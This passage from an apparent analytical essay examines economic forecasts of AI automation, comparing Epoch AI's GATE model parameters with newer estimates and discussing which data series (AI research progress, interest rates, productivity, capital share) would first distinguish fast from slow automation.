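Productivity data don't identify the adoption rate, however. If AI caused all of the recent US productivity growth above trend, it took over 0.4–0.7% of tasks in a year. If AI could do another 10% of tasks that firms don't yet use it for, the adoption rate is 4–7% of those tasks a year, and at 5% firms would need about 14 years to use AI for even half of them. But if AI could do only another 2%, the same productivity growth implies an adoption rate of 20–35%, and firms lag only slightly behind the technology.

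Unlike most changes, a longer adoption delay reduces both of GATE's misses. At a required return of 9%, a planner who expects to wait ten more years for the benefits values them 58% less. That would narrow the investment gap but leave most of it. The delay has little direct effect on when AI could do every task, but it would lower output and investment in the meantime, which would push that date back.

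Firms' own investment is a poor measure of AI adoption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that AI use is largely unconnected to capital spending, because many firms buy AI through cloud services or directly from developers. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead for records of which tasks people use AI for, linked to the output of their firm or sector. With several years of such records, researchers could see how long a new capability takes to raise output.

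Making ρ more negative would strengthen the drag from tasks that AI can't do, but the effect is smaller than one might expect. GATE's default of −0.65 is roughly in the middle of a range of published estimates, from about −0.15 to −1.2. If displaced workers move to other tasks, automating 12% of tasks in a year would raise output by about 16% at −1.2, compared with 23% at the default. Even at −5, the most negative value GATE allows, output would rise by 10%. Stopping workers from moving matters more. It would then take 19% automation to produce 23% growth at the default ρ, and the same automation would raise output by less than 3% at −5.

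A more negative ρ also delays the gains more than it removes them, because once AI can do every task, no human task is left to hold back the rest.

Researchers could estimate ρ from how firms shift their spending when AI makes some tasks cheaper. If the price of automated tasks halves relative to other tasks, firms' relative spending on them should fall by 24% if ρ is −0.65 and by 44% if it is −5. A software company, for example, would spend a larger share of its budget on testing and review as writing code became cheap. But an estimate from 2026 might not hold in 2030. In his review for Epoch AI, Golub calls GATE's constant ρ a significant limitation. He gives the example of AI that first makes experienced workers more valuable by doing their routine tasks, then later supervises or replaces them.

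Golub also points out that new tasks, such as taking part in medical trials of AI-developed drugs, may appear as AI takes over old ones. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out this way for people to remain necessary.

The last remedy in the table is to require machines for physical work. GATE's tasks differ only in complexity, so in the model a digital worker with enough computing power can lay bricks. If half the tasks at every level of complexity needed a robot that firms didn't have, AI would take over 6% of tasks in 2027 instead of 12%, and output would rise by 11%. The date when AI could do all office work need not change, but full automation would also have to wait for robots. Epoch AI left out the distinction between physical and office work partly because there are no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of what robots would need in order to do them.

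### GATE's technical inputs and newer estimates

All these changes would slow GATE down or shrink its predictions, but newer technical data support changes in the opposite direction. GATE's 70% annual growth in software efficiency halves the compute needed for a given result about every 16 months. The paper cites studies that put the halving time at 9 to 16 months, so Epoch AI chose the slow end of the range.

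Later estimates are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues list central figures of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The 10-fold figure is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he gives an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Eli estimates about 6.3-fold in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of using AI to reach a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The hardware figures in the table below come from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* and other Epoch AI data.

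| Quantity | GATE's default | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | 1.7-fold a year | 3-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Computing power per dollar | Rises 27.5% a year | Rose 2.3-fold between two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the GB300 |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025 |
| Computing power for running AI | 10^28 FLOP a year worldwide at the start of 2025 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year in one data centre |
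| Cost of a given AI performance | Falls 2.2-fold a year | Falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year |

GATE's assumption about chips fits the data best. The H100 led the surge in chip sales in 2023, and the GB300 was the best-selling AI chip by late 2025. At GATE's rate of 27.5% a year, a 2.3-fold gain takes about three and a half years, so the assumed rate is only slightly too low.

GATE's figure for the world's computing power for running AI looks much too low. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At full speed, that would be twice GATE's figure for the entire world. Data centres don't run at full speed, and Epoch AI deliberately lowered GATE's starting figure tenfold because much of the world's computing power wasn't available for AI. But this one site would match the figure even at half speed. Counting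 arithmetic operations may also understate growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

The fall in the cost of AI performance is harder to compare. *The Price of Progress* attributes it partly to economic forces such as competition, which lower prices without making the technology more efficient.

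The growth of software efficiency affects the dates most. The next table assumes that the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026 and that this figure grows 5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020. It also assumes GATE's default compute requirements and that AI gets the full benefit of extra computing power when it runs. Only the growth of software efficiency varies.

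| Growth in software efficiency | AI becomes able to do new tasks | Task share added each year | AI could do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year | Mid-2027 | 14 percentage points | About 2034 |
| 3-fold a year | Early 2027 | 18 percentage points | About 2032 |
| 10-fold a year | Mid-2026 | 26 percentage points | About 2030 |

These dates are only useful for comparing the rows. In the slowest case, the largest training run would have to grow about 170,000-fold by 2034, which nobody could afford without an enormous increase in output. The fastest case exceeds GATE's default cap of 10,000-fold on total software progress, which 10-fold annual growth would reach in four years. The cap hardly matters at 1.7-fold growth, so anyone who updates the growth rate also has to reconsider the cap.

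Productivity data point in the opposite direction. With 10-fold software growth, AI would already be gaining the ability to do another 26% of tasks each year, but measured productivity suggests that firms automated less than 1% in the past year. Slow adoption or higher compute requirements could explain the difference. However, to keep the 2034 date with 10-fold software growth, the compute requirement would have to be about 10^43 FLOP, 100 times the maximum GATE allows.

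GATE took its default requirement from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Ho notes that the report's original forecast of human-level AI around 2050 may have been more than a decade too late because it underestimated software progress. GATE also assumes slow software progress, which may have been the report's main error.

Putting the 10-fold figure straight into GATE could also lead the model to count some progress twice, once as hardware and once as software. GATE treats software as a multiplier that improves with research spending and works equally well at any scale. But some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, replacing an older type of neural network with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor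 of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore come from bigger training runs, which GATE already counts as hardware, and that part would slow down if companies stopped enlarging their runs.

Better data may explain much of the rest. Companies now train models on carefully selected or artificially generated text, and it is unclear whether more research spending would keep producing such gains. The estimates are also sensitive to assumptions. Ho reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers found, because that paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time.

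Measurements of the same software at several scales would help separate these effects. The experiments above stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a modern training run. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the compute they have used for training since 2024. This would also improve estimates of how fast software is advancing.

### The risk of adding frictions until the model fits

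Potlogea and Ho worry that the more bottlenecks they add to make GATE's predictions less extreme, the more they may be forcing the model to give a desired answer. They therefore made the R&D wedge, investor uncertainty and limits on workers changing tasks optional.

Many combinations of parameters can match the investment data. Suppose $50 trillion is at stake, full automation has a 50% chance, and investors would capture 10% of the value. With a 12-year wait and a required return of 15%, the result is $470 billion, which is within the range of estimates for actual AI investment in 2025. None of these assumptions looks strange, but I chose them to match the estimates, and a 10% chance with 50% capture gives exactly the same figure. The match therefore doesn't show which values are right.

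Epoch AI left AI's effect on other research out of GATE partly because including it can make output grow without limit, which the planner's calculation can't handle. Potlogea and Ho think including it would presumably raise predicted growth. In his review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt says he disagrees with some of the model's choices and doesn't think he can compensate by changing its parameters. Adding every missing factor that slows growth, but none that speed it up, will lower GATE's predictions whether or not the real economy is growing slowly.

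A friction is more credible if its size is estimated from data other than the data the model missed. Researchers could, for instance, estimate the adoption rate from records of AI use and put it into GATE without adjusting anything else. If predicted investment then moved much closer to actual spending, that would support adoption delay as an explanation, because nobody would have used the spending data to choose the rate. If the model instead needed a new friction for every data series, its fit would be very little evidence that the frictions are real.

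## Can the first years of data tell fast automation from slow?

Suppose AI adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points to annual US productivity growth over five successive years. On a faster path, it adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 points. The paths are identical for two years and differ by only 0.1 points in the third, so the normal ups and downs of productivity would probably hide the difference until the fifth or sixth year. The two paths should differ sooner in data on AI research, but AI companies keep most of those data private.

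### How long the two paths look alike

In a typical year, US productivity growth differs from its average by about one percentage point. The table continues both paths for two more years and shows how often someone using all the data so far would pick the wrong one. It assumes this person considers the two paths equally likely and knows how fast productivity would grow without AI.

| Year | Slow path (points) | Fast path (points) | Gap (points) | Chance of picking the wrong path |
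|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | under 1% |

Nobody knows how fast productivity would grow without AI. Recent growth is 0.7 percentage points above its earlier average. If AI caused all of that excess, the data fit the fourth year of the fast path about as well as the seventh year of the slow one. If productivity would have grown at 2% without AI, the excess is only 0.1 points, which fits the first year of either path.

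Revisions make the two paths even harder to tell apart. For example, the revision to second-quarter growth in 2026 changed full-year growth by almost 0.2 points, more than the gap between the paths in year three.

Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology. The think tank CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour rises when firms shed surplus hours after a downturn. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. New technology could explain that, but capital growth also slowed, which CSIS thinks fits that explanation poorly. Erik Brynjolfsson believes the gains from AI have begun to appear, but even he says that confirming a trend will take several more periods of sustained growth (Fortune, 2026).

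Comparing industries could tell fast automation from slow sooner. If all the gains came in industries that make up a third of the economy, the gap between the two paths would be three times as large there, and shocks that hit every industry would cancel out when those industries were compared with the rest. If the difference between the two groups varied by one percentage point a year, the chance of error after five years would fall from 28% to about 4%.

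### Nordhaus's tests

Another approach is to look for structural changes that should come before explosive growth. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his model, firms produce output with labour and with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with information capital. If the elasticity is above one, information capital takes a growing share of income and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below one, labour limits growth and better computers eventually stop adding to it.

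Even in Nordhaus's explosive example, growth takes about 70 years to become extremely fast. The example assumes a constant labour force, capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25.

Nordhaus derived five signs to look for and added a sixth test, for productivity gains that official figures might miss. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now tracks three of the six every month. The last column shows its July 2026 readings, from *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

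| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
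| Unmeasured gains showing up outside information technology | Negative | Not tracked |

Nordhaus published the final version in 2021 and again concluded that growth of 20% a year is a century or more away, according to a summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

The estimate of a century comes from extending recent trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and in Nordhaus's simulation growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%. At that pace, the share would reach 80% around 2100. But a straight line is poorly suited to dating a growth explosion, since capital's share would presumably rise faster once AI began to replace people.

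Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain why past trends might give little warning. In standard growth theory, growth has been steady partly because investment can't produce more workers. If AI can do most or all human work, investment can produce digital workers, whose output can be reinvested in more of them and who also enlarge the research workforce. Using a published estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth accelerates if 1% more capital, including digital workers, directly raises output by more than about 0.68%. The same theory thus predicts steady growth before AI can replace workers and explosive growth afterwards. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

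The substitution test is also less decisive than Nordhaus suggests. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which growth becomes unlimited even though capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other at any given moment. This requires both that accumulating data makes capital better at each task and that more capital produces more data. Similarly, growth in GATE can pass 20% even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, because AI takes over the tasks themselves.

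Stanford's researchers dropped the capital–output ratio because they aren't sure which way it should move. Firms may build up capital before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio. Later, output per unit of capital would keep growing, which would lower it. A falling ratio is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than Nordhaus's table implies. The other two tests rely on figures that are hard to keep up to date or, by definition, missing from official accounts.

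Of the tracker's twelve indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The researchers see "no decisive evidence". They compare each indicator with the range that chance variation would produce if its trend had stopped in 2010. Anything in the top fifth of that range counts as at least mild evidence, and anything in the top twentieth counts as strong. Six indicators are in the top fifth, which looks high because chance alone should put only two or three there.

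However, this method counts trends that began before today's AI as positive evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have continued to rise as they did before. An AI boom would eventually have to appear in the productivity indicators, but these have not departed from their recent levels.

### Long-term interest rates

Investors could in principle react before any of these trends change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. People have less reason to save for 2050 if they expect to be much richer by then, and none if they expect to be dead, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

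If investors normally require 2% a year, they will pay about $55 for a bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation. If they see a 10% chance that AI will make the $100 worthless to them by then, because they will be either extremely rich or dead, they will pay 10% less, about $50, and the yield rises to only 2.4%. If they see a 50% chance, they will pay about $28, and the yield rises to 4.4%. Low long-term rates therefore suggest that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but are consistent with a modest chance of it.

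In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Rates now fit the fast path a little better. The Stanford tracker classes the 10-year real rate as mild evidence for it because the rate is high but still within its historical range. However, a 10-year rate covers a much shorter period than the rates in the post, so it might not move much if expectations about the 2040s changed.

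Higher interest rates would also be hard to interpret. Government deficits can raise them, and so can hyperscalers that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, even if the data centres turn out to be a bad investment.

Some critics reject the link between AI and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mainly meant more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would be worth less in the future. But AI might also create products that no amount of money can buy today. Someone who expected a treatment for ageing in 2045 would have a strong reason to save for it.

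Others doubt that fear of extinction would make people spend more. Someone who borrows heavily expecting the world to end has to repay the loan if it doesn't, so planning for survival may be more sensible. These objections weaken low interest rates as evidence against fast automation, because investors might expect fast automation without pushing rates up.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

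The earliest signs would probably come from AI research, where AI helps to build its successors. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated, acceleration is self-sustaining, with no need for more researchers or chips, if:

return to research × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

All three terms are elasticities. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It reflects both how productive researchers are and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the return is the first growth rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, so they set the return at one.

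The second term is how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable. It is the hardest to measure, because a model that scores higher on benchmarks may not be more useful to researchers.

The third term measures how much AI's capabilities improve when algorithms get better. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points, and a doubling adds about 4.5. They derive these figures from the effect of more training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect.

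A 1% increase in research effort improves algorithms by 1%, which adds 0.065 points of capability. For the loop to keep accelerating progress, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%, so each full point must raise it by about 15%. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Studies had found no clear productivity gain by February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain spread over those points is about 9% per point, compounded.

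At 9%, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. Each 1% of research effort that people and chips add eventually brings in another 1.3% from AI. But the gains shrink with each pass through the loop, so AI can't keep progress accelerating by itself.

### How fragile the calibration is

The table changes one assumption at a time. The first row repeats the published values, and the others are hand calculations.

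| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 32% | 9% |
| Better algorithms add half as much capability as extra compute does | 31% | 9% |
| AI makes researchers 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not 4 times | 15% | 2–4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |

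Two of these changes reverse the conclusion. The 10-fold rate for algorithms is Anson Ho's best guess. The gain per point has probably been rising, since early coding assistants were far less useful than current ones. The recent gain could therefore be large enough to sustain acceleration even if the average over 16 points is not.

However, the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from their own estimates and covers their tasks, not research as a whole. The engineers also used Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model's score. The figures of 1.4 to 2 times come from METR's survey of technical workers.

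Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If that much extra effort produced only the usual progress in algorithms, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

Estimates of the return to research vary too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research, which would lower the required gain to 8–13% per point. The paper also cites evidence that experiments could become a bottleneck if they need ever more compute as models grow.

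One experiment suggests that AI agents run out of research ideas faster than people do. Cunningham and METR colleagues measured how well agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement, and its returns held up better. However, the experiment covered only one task, which was already rather well explored.

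Most of the missing data are inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the following, among other things:

| Missing data | What they would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithms improve |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | How fast research effort grows |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes directly |
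| Trials comparing researchers who use more and less capable AI | Research effort gained per point |
| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both | Whether a shortage of one limits the other |
| Tests of the same algorithms at several scales | Whether better algorithms help without more compute |
| Changes in companies' cost of raising money as their AI improves | How strongly capability feeds back into budgets |

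For research spending on running AI, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data at all, although it affects two of the three terms.

### Adding the economy to the loop

The condition above holds computing power fixed. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek let it grow with output. As Cunningham and colleagues present their result, acceleration in algorithms sustains itself if the strengths of three kinds of loop add up to more than one:

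research loop + training and data loop + research-compute loop > 1

The strength of the research loop is the three-term product from before. In the training and data loop, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and produces more data, and these make AI more capable. Its strength is the effect of capability on output multiplied by the effect of compute and data on capability. In the research-compute loop, the extra output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improve algorithms. Its strength is the product of the effects of capability on output, research compute on algorithms, and algorithms on capability. The formula assumes that investment in compute and data rises in proportion to output.

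A rough calculation shows how strong the economic loops would have to be for all the loops to sum to one. If the research loop is 0.56, data is left out and two thirds of research spending goes on compute, each point of capability would have to raise output by about 4%. At that rate, world output would have almost doubled over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. AI has added perhaps 1% to output in the United States, so the loop through the whole economy is very weak so far.

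The result looks different if "output" means one company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue has far more than doubled since February 2025, so a feedback loop through its own budget could already be strong. But much of that growth came from customers discovering AI, which can't continue forever. A calculation for a single company also ignores the rise in chip prices when the whole industry buys more chips.

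### Why research could accelerate first

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The research loop requires only narrow capabilities. An AI that becomes very good at optimizing code could help build an even better optimizer, while its ability to run a hospital or negotiate a contract barely changes.

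A narrow acceleration could easily happen because AI learns fastest where it can check its own answers. For example, an AI agent can test a change to a training program and see whether the program runs faster. In most work, feedback is slower and less certain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to extend to mathematics, games and software, where it would have some economic effect.

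Whether faster progress in algorithms then spreads to the wider economy depends on how much each improvement still adds to broad capabilities. If a lack of data on practical work shrinks that contribution, progress in algorithms can accelerate while economic output does not. Narrow AI could also discover a way to learn from very few examples and quickly become more useful everywhere.

A narrow acceleration may also be brief. If AI improves only one of two algorithms that a system needs, the other eventually limits progress. Some improvements have a limit of their own. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, so a few months of faster progress wouldn't show that the acceleration will last.

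The time each trip around the loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without shooting towards infinity at a fixed date. It would do that only if the time between generations of AI shrank towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, which allows at most four completely new models a year unless developers find ways round this. The time between generations would therefore be useful to track.

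Still, research could change much faster than the statistics can show. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI fully automated AI research, the return to research stayed at 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottlenecks appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the two-path example, it would take several times as long to tell the paths apart using productivity data.

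AI does a growing share of AI research, though the field is not close to full automation. At Anthropic, the proportion of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Companies use new models internally before selling them, so much of this progress could happen out of public view.

Revenue is a weaker signal when companies don't release their best models, because customers can pay only for what companies sell. A developer that keeps its best model internal could have flat revenue while its research accelerates. It might even hold revenue down by giving computing power to its own AI researchers instead of customers. OpenAI's flat revenue since September 2026 would be consistent with either this explanation or weak demand, although insiders blame disappointing new models. Rapid revenue growth is ambiguous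 too, because businesses may just be catching up with what older models could already do.

### Which series would diverge first?

The next table ranks the available data series by how soon they would probably differ between fast and slow automation. The order is a judgement that broadly follows the sequence Soto and colleagues expect for a general-purpose technology, with capabilities first, then investment and adoption, then productivity and jobs.

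| Rank | Series | Favours fast automation | Favours slow automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research inside AI companies | Each point of capability adds more than about 15% to research effort | The gain stays well below 15% as AI runs out of easy improvements |
| 2 | Capabilities of new models | Progress speeds up even in work that is hard to check | Progress is steady, or speeds up only in coding and mathematics |
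| 3 | Long-term real interest rates | 30-year rates rise by several points without a jump in government borrowing | Rates stay within their historical range |
| 4 | Hyperscaler capex | Spending keeps growing after 2028 | Spending falls back to replacing old hardware |
| 5 | Developer revenue | Sales keep multiplying as prices fall | Sales flatten while data centres have spare capacity |
| 6 | Firms' use of AI | Firms hand over whole workflows | More firms use AI, but only for a small part of their work |
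| 7 | Jobs in exposed occupations | Hiring falls steadily, especially for young workers | Hiring follows the rest of the economy |
| 8 | Productivity gap between industries | Exposed industries pull further ahead each year | The gap stays about the same |
| 9 | Economy-wide productivity | Growth rises for several years in a row | Growth returns to 1.5–2% a year |
| 10 | Capital's share of income | The share rises much faster than before | The share stays on its old trend |

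Interest rates could move earlier if investors learned about progress inside the companies, but so much else affects rates that few people would recognize the signal. Capex is a less useful indicator than interest rates because companies sign contracts years ahead. For example, Wachter and Wachter assume the same investment path through 2028 in all three of their scenarios, so spending up to then can't distinguish between them.

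Soto and colleagues suggest following unemployment and labour-force participation among people aged 20 to 24, as well as layoffs and job openings in the information industry. Early evidence suggests that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs, so layoff data alone could miss the effect. Soto and colleagues also track the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length has been doubling every several months, but the measure covers mainly software and machine learning, so an acceleration limited to those fields would also show up in it.

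The earliest series are therefore the least informative about the wider economy. Faster research would be strong evidence that AI was improving its own algorithms, but only weak evidence that it would soon do most jobs. The second row can help connect research progress to job automation if researchers test AI on messy, long-running work as well as on problems with clear answers. If progress on both kinds of task sped up together, fast automation would become much more likely, even if productivity growth were still around 2%.

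Outsiders can currently see the data in the first row only when companies choose to publish it. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard figures, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms improve.
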